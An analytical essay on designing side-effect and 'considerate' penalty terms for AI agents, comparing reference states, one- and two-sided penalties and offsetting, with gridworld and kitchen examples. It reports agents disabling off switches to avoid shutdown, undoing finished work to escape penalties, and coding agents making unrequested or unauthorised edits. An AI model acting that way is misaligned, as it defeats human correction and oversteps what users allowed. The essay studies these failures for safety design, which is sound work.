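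The margin by which an action beats the default also limits how much of its own reward the agent would give up to take that action. In the garden with a four-step detour, leaving out the reward the agent itself gives up to build, the fence beats doing nothing by 20 · α₂ − 4, which is Alice's gain minus Bob's detour. The term therefore fails the test at any α₂ above 0.2, although the agent doesn't build the fence until α₂ passes 2.7. Between those two weights, the agent has a motive to build the fence but doesn't build it. If fences became easier to build, it might start building them without any change to its reward function.

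### What the test does not settle

A failed test shows that the term rewards some departure from the default, but that departure may be good. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues has two gridworlds with conveyor belts. In one, the agent should leave a plate of sushi alone. In the other, its job is to take a vase off the belt before it falls. The movements are nearly the same, but taking the vase is acceptable because somebody assigned that task. Without that assignment, a term that rewarded saving the vase would fail the test, as would one that rewarded taking the sushi.

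The same goes for the agent that smashes a vat to free a trapped person. The reward for that person's gain fails the test because it makes the rescue worthwhile. Designers should therefore check which policy scored highest, and consult the people affected, before discarding a term.

The choice of default matters just as much. Krakovna and colleagues want the default to represent what would happen anyway, even if that isn't safe or sensible, and they leave the choice to others. Lindner and colleagues point out that for an agent driving on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. If that is the default, steering to avoid the crash counts as interference unless steering is part of the task. A designer could also make any term pass the test by choosing the policy it rewards most as the default. In the Cookies kitchen, for example, a robot whose default is to preheat the oven has no motive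 to do otherwise. The test is therefore informative only if the designer chooses the default first, for reasons unrelated to the term.

Random events complicate the test, because W is an average. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent whose default is to stand still in a room. One time in ten, a person comes in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person when that happens, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. They suggest requiring the default to be the best policy for each possible outcome of the random events, instead of on average. In a simulator, a designer can do this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random events. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

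The test can also miss interference that benefits the agent only in combination with the task. Suppose the agent gets 10 for taking the vase off the belt and loses 1 for every step on which the room differs from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. With the task reward at zero, standing still loses nothing and no policy can do better, so this penalty passes the test. (Krakovna and colleagues proved a similar result for their own term when it measures losses from the default outcome and chance plays no part.) But once the designer restores the 10 points, the best policy is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. The vase then falls and breaks, as it would have done anyway, and the penalties stop. The agent puts the vase back only to escape the penalty, and the test can't reveal this because it gives the agent no reason to touch the vase.

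### Running the trained agent without its task

Nobody can list every policy open to a robot in a real kitchen or a language model with access to a company's files, but a designer can remove the task and watch what the trained agent does. One way is to run the default in one copy of a simulated kitchen and the agent in another for the same number of steps, then list every difference between the two kitchens at the end. For each difference, the designer works out whose attainable value rose or fell. Gains matter as much as losses because the test is meant to find unrequested favours. Alamdari and colleagues suggested in 2021 that designers check a trained policy in simulation while varying the environment, as software testers do. In the kitchen, that could mean changing who cooks next or which cupboards are open.

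Language models may start projects of their own when they have no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project at once and worked on it over several cycles. One designed a new search algorithm based on the behaviour of ants, then wrote code for it and looked for bugs. But the instructions encouraged exploration, and the agents had only a memory and a way to message the operator, so they had no shared files to rearrange. A test for interference would have to give agents a copy of a workspace that other people use.

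Another option is to give the agent a request that calls for no change. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) resumed 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a simulated user ask only "how" and "why" questions. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had handled errors in a particular way, and the model agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files.

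However, counting edits is a crude measure. A person who checked ten of the automated verdicts disagreed with three, all about changes to comments or documents that didn't affect how the program ran. Lim and Neo kept the strict count, which makes sense for measuring whether an agent acts without being asked. But a designer interested in other people's attainable value would want to separate those edits from changes that break a colleague's work.

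Agents also need watching while they have a task, partly to catch cases like the vase. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a method, using 201 office tasks that each come with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's successful changes from the starting state, then checks separately whether the agent met the goal and whether it changed anything outside the list. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before changing anything. Among successful runs on clear requests, the figure was 4.1%. These records cover only permission, so a test of a considerate term would also need to record what each person gained or lost.

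An agent that never does anything would pass most of these checks, so the test set should include cases that need action. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents made unnecessary changes to working code in 35 to 65% of cases. When the agents were told to reproduce the bug first, and that they could leave the code alone if it was already fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly did nothing in 80.5% of cases, up from 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. But the same instructions also made both models more likely to wrongly leave the code alone when the bug was only partly fixed. Sonnet did so in 81.3% of those cases, up from 70.7%.

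All these agents made unrequested changes without a considerate term, so such changes in an agent that has one would not show that the term caused them. A designer could test this by training a second copy with α₂ set to 0 and putting both copies in the same situations. If the copy with the term preheats the oven far more often than the other, the term is the likely reason.

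## Penalizing losses without rewarding gains

The expected-value term fails the no-reward test whenever the agent could leave others better off than doing nothing would. The simplest repair is to stop paying for improvements. For this purpose Alamdari and colleagues replaced the average value of the final state with

Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s′ is the final state, s₀ is the state in which the agent started, and min picks the smaller of the two values. The initial state is the reference state here. If a kitchen was worth 14 to a student and is now worth 10, the term counts 10. If it is now worth 16, the term counts 14.

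Rewriting the minimum shows that it works as a penalty:

min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0)

The agent cannot change V(s₀), so if every policy finishes and there is no discounting, only the loss affects its choice. Such a term is a one-sided penalty. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) did related work on agents that compute a plan from a model instead of learning by trial and error. They define negative side effects by how they affect other agents' agency and look for plans that keep those effects small.

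In a kitchen where nothing changes by itself, the one-sided penalty passes the no-reward test, because doing nothing leaves everyone at V(s₀), the highest value the term can take. If the milk can spoil or someone else can make a mess, doing nothing may fall short of that maximum, and the agent again has an incentive to step in.

### The oven under three rules

In the 2019 version of their paper on side effects, Krakovna and colleagues already separated the choice of how to treat gains from the rest of the penalty's design. Their general formula subtracts the value of the actual state from the value of the reference state and passes the difference d through a function f. If f(d) = max(d, 0), the penalty counts only losses. The penalty becomes two-sided if f(d) = |d|, because a gain then counts against the agent as much as a loss of the same size. Using d itself restores the plain term, which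 rewards gains and penalizes losses.

In the Cookies kitchen, turning on the oven takes the acting agent 1 step and saves the next agent 2. Alamdari and colleagues ran this kitchen only with terms that pay for gains, but the formulas give the other results directly:

| Rule | Effect of the preheated oven on the term | Change in the agent's total | Does it turn on the oven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for gains, charge for losses | +2α₂ | 2α₂ − 1 | if α₂ is above 0.5 |
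| Charge for losses only | 0 | −1 | never |
| Charge for any change | −2α₂ | −2α₂ − 1 | never |

The one-sided and two-sided penalties differ when the next agent's gain is a side effect of the acting agent's own task. Suppose the acting agent has just used the oven for its own dish, and switching it off takes a step. Under the one-sided penalty, the agent leaves the oven on, because it earns nothing for that step. Under the two-sided penalty, it switches the oven off whenever α₂ is above 0.5, to avoid the penalty for making the next agent's baking easier.

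Penalizing only losses also makes the weight easier to choose. Every α₂ above 0.5 now makes the robot wash its dirty pan and leave the oven alone, which no α₂ did with the plain term. In the garden, a weight of 10 on Alice no longer produces a fence. If her value at the start already reflects that Bob will cross, keeping him out is an improvement for her and adds no reward, while Bob's detour counts as a loss.

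A very high weight still causes a different problem, because it makes the robot give up a large reward to spare someone else a small loss. Suppose the robot needs the last of the milk for a dish worth 40 points, and the next student would lose 1 point without it. With α₂ at 50, the robot gives up the dish.

### A cap for each person

Suppose two people share a kitchen that is worth −4 to each of them. The robot could rearrange it so that it is worth −1 to one and −6 to the other. The effect on the term depends on where the designer puts the minimum:

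| What the term measures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Average, with one cap on the average | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Average, with a cap on each person's value | −4 | −5 | −1 |

The plain average rewards the rearrangement, because one person gains 3 and the other loses only 2. A cap on the average neither rewards nor penalizes it, since the average has not fallen. A cap on each person's value removes the gain of 3 and keeps the loss of 2, so the robot is penalized for the rearrangement. The doll stayed where it was for the same reason, since the majority's savings could not cancel agent 6's longer walk.

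People get this protection only if each V in the formula represents one person. Alamdari and colleagues also allow a V to represent the combined values of a group. A designer who supplies a single value function for "the household" applies the cap to the household's total rather than to each member, perhaps without noticing.

Several of the value functions may instead be guesses about one person, and the cap then applies to each guess. Say the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that a student would gain 5 from having the salt on a lower shelf, and a 10% chance that the student has a bad back and would lose 5. On average the student gains 4, but the capped term counts the likely gain as zero and subtracts 0.5 for the unlikely loss. The designer could average the guesses about each person before applying the cap, but would need to know which value functions belong to whom. Alamdari and colleagues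 wrote out such a version for the plain sum, but not for the capped one.

The cap treats chance the same way, and a medical example shows why someone might want that. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have the same average survival rate, 80%, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived.

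The one-sided penalty matches the doctors' judgment if each patient's chance of survival is measured just after treatment. That chance is 0.5 at the start, 1 for a cured patient, 0.5 for one who is still ill and 0 for one who has died. Treatment 1 lowers nobody's chance. Treatment 2 takes 20% of patients from 0.5 to 0, an expected loss of 0.1, which equals the harm Richens and colleagues calculate. But if survival is measured after the disease has run its course, each treatment leaves 80% alive and 20% dead, and the penalty is the same for both. Richens and colleagues avoid this by comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened to that same patient without treatment. This comparison requires a causal model because it can't be made from survival statistics alone.

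Even with a cap for each person, the formula adds up losses across people, so one student who has to walk ten steps further counts the same as ten students who each have to walk one step further. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) warn that summing individuals' expected harms can give inappropriate answers, and they draw on decision theory for alternatives.

### Compensation

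The cap removes the reward only for gains above the reference state. Below that state, the agent is still fully rewarded for any value it restores, whether or not the help is related to the damage. In their 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues concede that the best policy might cause harm while "doing just enough good to counterbalance" it.

The dirty pan can illustrate this if we add another made-up favour, setting out the student's ingredients. As before, the pan lowers the student's value from 14 to 10, and washing it takes the robot 2 steps. Setting out the ingredients takes the robot 1 step and saves the student 4. Both caring coefficients are 1.

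| After cooking, the robot | Robot's cost | Value to the student | Total, plain term | Total, one-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the pan dirty | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| washes the pan | 2 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| leaves the pan, sets out the ingredients | 1 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| washes the pan, sets out the ingredients | 3 | 18 | 15 | 11 |

Once the pan is dirty, the student's attainable value is 4 points below the reference of 14. The robot can recover those points by washing the pan, which takes 2 steps, or by setting out the ingredients, which takes 1, so it sets out the ingredients. Washing the pan as well would raise the value to 18, but it would take 2 more steps and the extra 4 points earn no reward, so the robot leaves the pan dirty. With the plain term, the robot would have done both jobs, so in this case not rewarding gains leads to less cleaning up.

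Switching to a two-sided penalty doesn't help, because the student's total value has not changed, so the penalty is zero. The no-reward test doesn't reveal the problem either, because without a task the robot never dirties the pan and has no damage to compensate for.

The robot only estimates that nobody has lost anything by the student's values. The pan is certainly dirty, but the gain is uncertain because the student may have wanted to cook something else. The student was also never asked to agree to the exchange.

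A cap for each person at least limits compensation to that person's own value, so a benefit to Bob cannot offset damage to Alice. A designer can also divide each person's value by concern, with separate value functions for clean equipment and for having the ingredients ready, so that ready ingredients cannot make up for a dirty pan. Krakovna and colleagues had already applied this idea to an agent's own abilities. They pointed out that if an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, a penalty for losing empowerment, meaning influence over which future states come about, could miss the change because the agent might have as much influence as before. Their own measure treats each possible future state separately and counts only the ones that have become harder to reach.

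Dividing values this way requires the designer to list the concerns, and one attraction of using people's value was that it avoided such lists. Finer divisions also make the penalty block more exchanges that people would gladly accept, such as using up the cheap pasta and replacing it with a better kind.

### The case for paying for gains

When nobody is below the reference, the one-sided penalty makes the agent indifferent to helping. If the robot can put the spices back on either of two equally close shelves, and one of them suits the student better, both choices earn the same reward. Which one a trained robot picks may depend on chance details of its training. If the better shelf is one step further away, the robot doesn't use it.

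This indifference applies to gains of any size. Lindner and colleagues argue that their chemical-plant controller should use its free method of capturing carbon dioxide, but a one-sided penalty would give it no reason to, and a single extra step would be enough to deter it. The same applies to a gas leak that began before the robot arrived, because people's value at the start already includes the danger, so stopping the leak is a gain. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good surprises may be unlikely, but think designers should still include them in the analysis.

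The objection goes beyond rare discoveries. A student who has never been able to reach the top shelf can only gain from a better arrangement, and a one-sided penalty gives that gain no weight. It protects whatever advantages people already have when the robot arrives. It also gives the same score to two changes that each take 1 point from one person, even if one gives 10 points to each of nine others and the other benefits no one. Alamdari and colleagues (2024) say that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to maximizing everyone's combined welfare. Their paper presents both the plain sum and the one-sided penalty, but the plain sum fits that aim much better.

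But rewarding good effects requires a way to recognize them. In another version of Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, the penalty counts the total mass of waste, so the controller prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Value functions can distinguish toxic waste from harmless oxygen, but only as well as the designer has specified them, and Lindner and colleagues call this an open problem.

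Errors in the value functions also do more damage when gains are rewarded. Suppose a robot compares fifty ways to rearrange a kitchen, none of which would help. Its estimates will be too high for some of them, and if it is rewarded for gains, it picks the one it overestimates most. Under a one-sided penalty, an overestimate above the reference earns no reward, so the robot has no reason to act on it.

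A middle course is to reward gains at a lower rate than losses are penalized. Let g be the fraction of each gain that counts. The plain term has g = 1, the one-sided penalty has g = 0, and the two-sided penalty has g = −1. In the kitchen, the robot still washes its pan when α₂ is above 0.5, but it now preheats the oven only when 2 · g · α₂ is above 1. With g at 0.25, the robot washes the pan and leaves the oven alone for any α₂ between 0.5 and 2. It would still stop the gas leak, because a gain of 1,000 counts for 250 before weighting.

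Richens and colleagues propose nearly the same thing. They prove that the expected utility of an action, compared with a default action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. They subtract an additional λ times the expected harm, so that each unit of harm requires 1 + λ units of benefit to offset it. They call λ the agent's harm aversion, and λ = 3 corresponds to g = 0.25.

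A ratio that works in a kitchen may be far too low elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies by 20, although the return has about a one-in-six chance of being negative, in which case her loss is 20 times as large. By the paper's definitions, the expected benefit of multiplying is about 13 times the expected harm. An assistant with λ = 3 would still multiply by 20, and λ would have to be above 12 to prevent this.

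The choice of ratio alone can also determine the answer. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique of this approach, applies a weighted rule to two treatments, where switching from one to the other either benefits or harms each patient. Based on the data, the probability of benefit is between 1/2 and 2/3. If harm and benefit count equally, the rule favours the switch. If harm counts more than twice as much, the rule rejects it. For weights in between, the data don't determine whether the rule favours the switch.

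### Charging for gains as well

The argument for a two-sided penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, devised for agents whose task reward might be wrong. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task, and the agent pays for every change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

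Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then acted as well as possible. The goals can be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to make an agent avoid side effects. Their explanation is that breaking a machine or blocking a corridor interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer intended.

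They acknowledge that penalizing increases seems odd, since nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the right task, but they justify it with the case of shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch an agent off to correct it. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so hiding from the designers raises its score on almost every goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty for decreases alone would not apply to hiding, whereas a penalty for any change would be large.

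Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the off switch. The agent using the full method left the switch alone and also passed four other tests, including one on avoiding pushing a crate into a corner and one on avoiding bumping into a person. An agent penalized only for decreases passed those four but disabled the switch. Both agents had a perfect model of the gridworld and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model also disabled the switch, because the penalty for a delayed effect was too small.

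Loss-only variants also did worse than two-sided ones in an interruption test that Krakovna and colleagues reported in 2019, but both kinds measured what the agent itself could reach, not what other people could.

That difference weakens the argument for a considerate term. When a robot disables its off switch, it gains abilities, but the people around it lose a way to stop it. A one-sided penalty on their value already covers that loss if their value functions include being able to switch the robot off. An experiment in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows how much measuring the agent's own abilities differs from measuring other people's value. The experiment tested a variant of the penalty without the absolute value signs, which penalizes the agent for increases in its own abilities and rewards it for decreases. This variant produced the same policies as the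 full penalty in that experiment. Applied to other people's value, the same formula would reward a robot for making them worse off.

Nayebi's later paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits an agent's objective into five parts with strictly ranked weights. Two of the parts are deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch, and another is an extension of attainable utility preservation. The agent therefore does not have to rely on its low-impact penalty to accept being switched off.

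A better reason to penalize other people's gains is that an estimated gain may be unwelcome, like the interruptions that annoyed PEARL's players. If a robot can rearrange the cupboards without reducing its own reward, the one-sided penalty leaves it indifferent between doing so and leaving them alone. Even a small penalty on gains would make it leave them alone.

The full two-sided penalty does much more than break ties, because it also discourages changes that people want. In the example of the two medical treatments, the average change in a patient's chance of survival just after treatment is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 2, so the penalty favours treatment 1, which harms nobody, over treatment 2, which kills a fifth of its patients. But the penalty for leaving every patient untreated is zero, so unless curing them is the agent's assigned task, the agent does best by leaving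 them untreated, and half of them die.

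## Choosing the state from which losses are measured

The one-sided penalty compares the kitchen the robot leaves with the kitchen it found, so it also counts losses that other people cause. The robot can therefore raise its reward by preventing those losses. Whether it has this incentive depends on the reference state.

In the 2019 version of their side-effects paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared three reference states:

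- the initial state, in which the agent started
- the default outcome, which is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start
- the stepwise reference, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action

Suppose a robot starts work at 9:00 and dirties a pan at 9:10, and a student drinks the last of the milk at 9:20. If losses are measured at 9:30, the initial state has milk and a clean pan. The default outcome has a clean pan but no milk, because the student would have drunk it anyway. The stepwise reference has a dirty pan and no milk, because skipping the robot's latest action would change neither.

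Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise reference, link each choice to an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The initial state makes sense if people have already arranged things well, and the default outcome if processes already under way will do so. The stepwise reference makes sense if those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people would.

### Hiding the milk

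A penalty that gives no credit for gains can still reward interference, as a made-up example shows. A and B share a kitchen with one serving of milk left, and the kitchen is initially worth 10 to each of them. If the robot does nothing, A drinks the milk, leaving the kitchen worth 10 to A and 6 to B. If the robot hides the milk where only B will look, the kitchen is worth 6 to A and 10 to B. The table sums the capped values, min(V(outcome), V(reference)), over the people the designer has included.

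| Reference state | Who counts | Robot does nothing | Robot hides the milk | Effect of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state (10 and 10) | B only | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Initial state (10 and 10) | A and B equally | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Default outcome (10 and 6) | B only | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Default outcome (10 and 6) | A and B equally | 16 | 12 | −4 |

If losses are measured from the initial state, A's drink lowers B's attainable value from 10 to 6, and a robot that counts only B earns 4 by preventing it. A designer could leave A out by accident, for instance if A is a visitor. If the robot counts both equally, hiding the milk ties with leaving it out, so the robot hides it if B's caring coefficient is even slightly higher than A's.

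With the default outcome as the reference, B starts from 6. B's extra 4 points are now a gain, which earns the robot nothing, while A's loss of 4 counts in full. If only B counts, hiding the milk neither raises nor lowers the robot's reward.

The problem depends partly on how the designer calculates the values. B's starting value of 10 doesn't account for A being about to drink the milk. If the value function included this, B would start at 6, and measuring losses from the initial state would give the same results as measuring them from the default outcome. But each person's value function would then need to include a forecast of what everyone else will do. Value functions are much easier to write if they assume each person has the kitchen to themselves, and in that case the forecast has to come from the reference state.

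### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reference states in a small gridworld restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can take the sushi off the belt on the way without extra steps, so even a weak incentive to interfere is enough to make it do so.

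The penalties in this experiment measured what the agent itself could still do. One of them, relative reachability, rates how easily the agent could get from its present state x to every other state s. The rating R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in s, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise a number that shrinks with every step the journey takes. The penalty is the average drop in these ratings compared with the reference state:

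penalty = average over all states s of max(R(reference; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a room has two vases and the agent can break either. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. If we ignore the number of steps, the agent can reach all four from the start. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler penalty, called unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the reference state. It is already at its maximum of 1 after the agent breaks one vase, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the other.

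The scores ran from 0 for taking the sushi to 1 for leaving it alone. The relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalties both scored 0 with the initial state as the reference, and close to 1 with either of the other references. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The researchers had tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that performed best, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the zeros. Penalizing only losses, rather than every change, made little difference.

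The agent penalized for unreachability left the sushi alone even when the penalty was measured from the initial state, but only because the penalty had no effect on its choices. The agent could never return to the initial state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with a pallet moving towards a person. Their agent blocked the pallet when it measured changes from the initial state, but let it pass when it used the default outcome or the stepwise reference.

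In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi belt again, with an agent rewarded for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This time, interfering meant taking a longer route to the goal. One version had no reference state. The other ran the default policy alongside the agent and rewarded the agent for a future task only up to the level that the default outcome allowed. The table shows how often each agent interfered per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

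| How the agent values future tasks | No reference state | Default outcome as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1 | 0 |
| Approximation by a neural network | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

The exact agents took the sushi every time without the reference and never with it. The network, which estimated how quickly the agent could get from one state to another, was less reliable, but the reference still removed more than 90% of the interference. The reference did not make the agents more careless elsewhere. With or without it, agents using the network broke a vase 0.12 times per episode and pushed a box into a corner 0.22 times.

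However, the version without a reference in the 2020 comparison also rewards gains, so the drop from 1 to 0 could come from capping the reward, using the default outcome, or both. In the 2019 experiment, agents with loss-only penalties took the sushi when the penalty measured losses from the initial state and left it alone when the penalty used the default outcome instead, so a cap by itself was not enough to prevent interference.

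Both experiments concern the agent's own abilities, and a considerate term would behave differently. If the term includes the diner, taking the sushi counts as a loss to the diner whichever reference is used. The agent again has a motive to interfere if the term leaves out the diner but includes a customer further along who would also like the sushi. That customer is in the same position as B with the milk.

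### Why no policy beats the default

Krakovna and colleagues also proved that when losses are measured from the default outcome, their term never creates an interference incentive in a deterministic world, meaning one without chance, so no policy earns more from the term than the default policy does. The proof is short and carries over to other people's value.

Write s for the state a policy has reached after a certain number of steps, and d for the state the default policy would have reached after the same number. The term is then

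Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(d))

1. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than either of them, so min(V(s), V(d)) is at most V(d) for every value function V.
2. The probabilities P(V) are never negative, so the whole sum is at most Σ P(V) · V(d).
3. An agent that follows the default policy is in state d itself. For that agent, the minimum equals V(d), and the term reaches its upper limit exactly.
4. This holds at every step. Discounting shrinks both sides by the same factor, so no policy can collect more in total than the default does.

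Step 3 fails when the initial state is the reference. If the kitchen changes while the agent does nothing, the state is no longer the initial one, so the agent may earn less than the limit, and an agent that interferes may earn more. Chance also breaks step 3, because the agent may end up in a different state from the simulated one.

The proof assumes nothing about V except that the same function rates both states. So even a robot that has badly misjudged what the students want gets no incentive from this term alone to depart from the default. If the term is applied only at the end, the proof also requires every policy to run for the same number of steps.

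The guarantee allows ties, such as hiding the milk when only B counts. It also doesn't cover agents that have a task, and for them measuring losses from the default outcome causes other problems.

### Undoing finished work

When losses are measured against the default outcome, an agent may collect its reward and then undo its own work, which is called offsetting. For example, one agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.

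Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and episodes of 20 steps, which left the agent plenty of time to put the vase back. With the default outcome as the reference, an agent using relative reachability in its usual, discounted form returned the vase to the belt and so scored 0. With the initial state or the stepwise reference, every penalty performed well. Turner and colleagues built a similar test, which their agent passed with the stepwise reference and failed with the default outcome.

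Penalties that counted only losses and ignored how many steps it takes to reach a state avoided offsetting, even with the default outcome as the baseline. Rescuing the vase made no state unreachable, because the agent could put the vase back at any time. The penalty for the rescue was therefore zero, and the agent had no penalty to avoid by offsetting. Penalties that counted any change always led to offsetting.

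A one-sided penalty on other people's value should share some of this immunity. If the robot rescues a vase, the owner is better off than by default and nobody else has lost anything, so the robot gains nothing by putting the vase back. The motive to undo its work returns when the task itself leaves someone worse off. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that A asks the robot to bring the shared blender to A's room. The robot earns 10 on delivery. Having the blender is worth 6 to A, and B loses 4 while it is gone. Carrying it back to the kitchen takes 3 steps, and both caring coefficients are 1.

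| After delivering the blender, the robot | Total, plain term | Total, one-sided penalty from the default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| leaves it with A | 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| carries it back to the kitchen | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Under the one-sided penalty, the robot delivers the blender and then takes it away. A's benefit lies above the reference, so the robot receives no reward for providing it and no penalty for removing it. Measuring from the initial state doesn't change this, because only the robot moves the blender and the two references are therefore the same. The stepwise reference helps because it compares taking the blender away with leaving it in place, so taking it away counts as a loss of 6 to A.

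The agent also needs time for this. If the episode ends on delivery, the robot cannot take anything back, but it also has no time to clean up.

### The open door and the wind

The stepwise reference removes the motive for offsetting because it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. It never penalizes doing nothing. The drawback is that harm often arrives later than the action that caused it.

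In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the drop, the vase is still intact. One step later it is falling, and would be whatever the agent did on that step. By the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome. The agent's latest action therefore doesn't look harmful at any step.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it did nothing from now on. It makes one prediction from the current state and another from the reference state, and compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later moment, nine steps ahead in their experiments, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a discounted average over all later steps:

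rollout value of x = (1 − γ) · [V(x₀) + γ · V(x₁) + γ² · V(x₂) + …]

where x₀ is x itself and x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. Say a vase is worth 10, takes two steps to fall and is worth nothing once broken, and γ is 0.9. If the agent keeps hold of the vase, the rollout value is 10. If it lets go, the rollout value is 0.1 · (10 + 9) = 1.9. The agent therefore pays 8.1 as soon as it drops the vase.

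This still leaves a gap, which the 2020 paper illustrates with an agent that has to go to the store. The agent must open the door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the vase is worth 10 to its owner, closing the door takes one step, and there is no discounting.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty of 10, whether or not it intends to close the door behind it. On the next step, the door is already open in the reference state, so the vase will break there anyway. Closing the door saves the vase, but this counts as a gain relative to the reference state, and the agent gets no reward for gains.

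| How the term compares | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only, from the default outcome | −10 | −1 |
| Losses only, stepwise with rollouts | −10 | −11 |
| Any change, stepwise with rollouts | −10 | −21 |
| Losses and gains, stepwise with rollouts | −10 | −1 |

The agent closes the door if the term measures losses from the default outcome, in which the door never opened. It also closes the door under a stepwise term that rewards gains. A stepwise reference with a one-sided penalty gives it no incentive to close the door, because the term counts repairing the agent's own damage as a gain and ignores gains. A two-sided penalty with the same reference is worse because it penalizes the agent for saving the vase.

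The same problem arises with the robot's dirty pan. Washing it takes the robot 2 steps and restores 4 points to the next student. Under a stepwise one-sided penalty, the robot loses 4 points when it dirties the pan, and the dirty pan then becomes the reference state. Washing it would lose the robot another 2 points and earn nothing, so the robot never washes it, even though getting the robot to wash up was the first thing the considerate term was supposed to achieve.

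*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming example, in which a car must accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps moving by default. At a red light with a pedestrian ahead, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so an agent with the stepwise reference has no incentive to brake. The paper therefore recommends measuring losses from the default outcome, even though that reference permits offsetting.

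The comparison below covers the three reference states. The sushi and vase results come from the 2019 experiments with discounted relative reachability, and the door results come from the argument above, counting only losses.

| Reference state | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | no | yes | yes |
| Default outcome | yes | no | yes |
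| Stepwise reference | yes | yes | no |

The evidence conflicts on how the choice of reference state affects whether an agent lets people switch it off. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents left the off switch alone under every penalty measured from the initial state, but disabled it under the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility when these were measured from the default outcome. Turner and colleagues found that their agent disabled the switch when changes were measured from the initial state. Other details, such as how far ahead the agent plans, may matter as much as the reference state.

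### Looking for a better reference

Lindner and colleagues concluded from these cases that the field needs a new reference state. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own actions. The default outcome allows both, and the stepwise reference removes the motive for both. Lindner and colleagues propose distinguishing the two actions by their relation to the task. The agent should be free to close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should not put the vase back, because an intact vase is the result the task was meant to produce.

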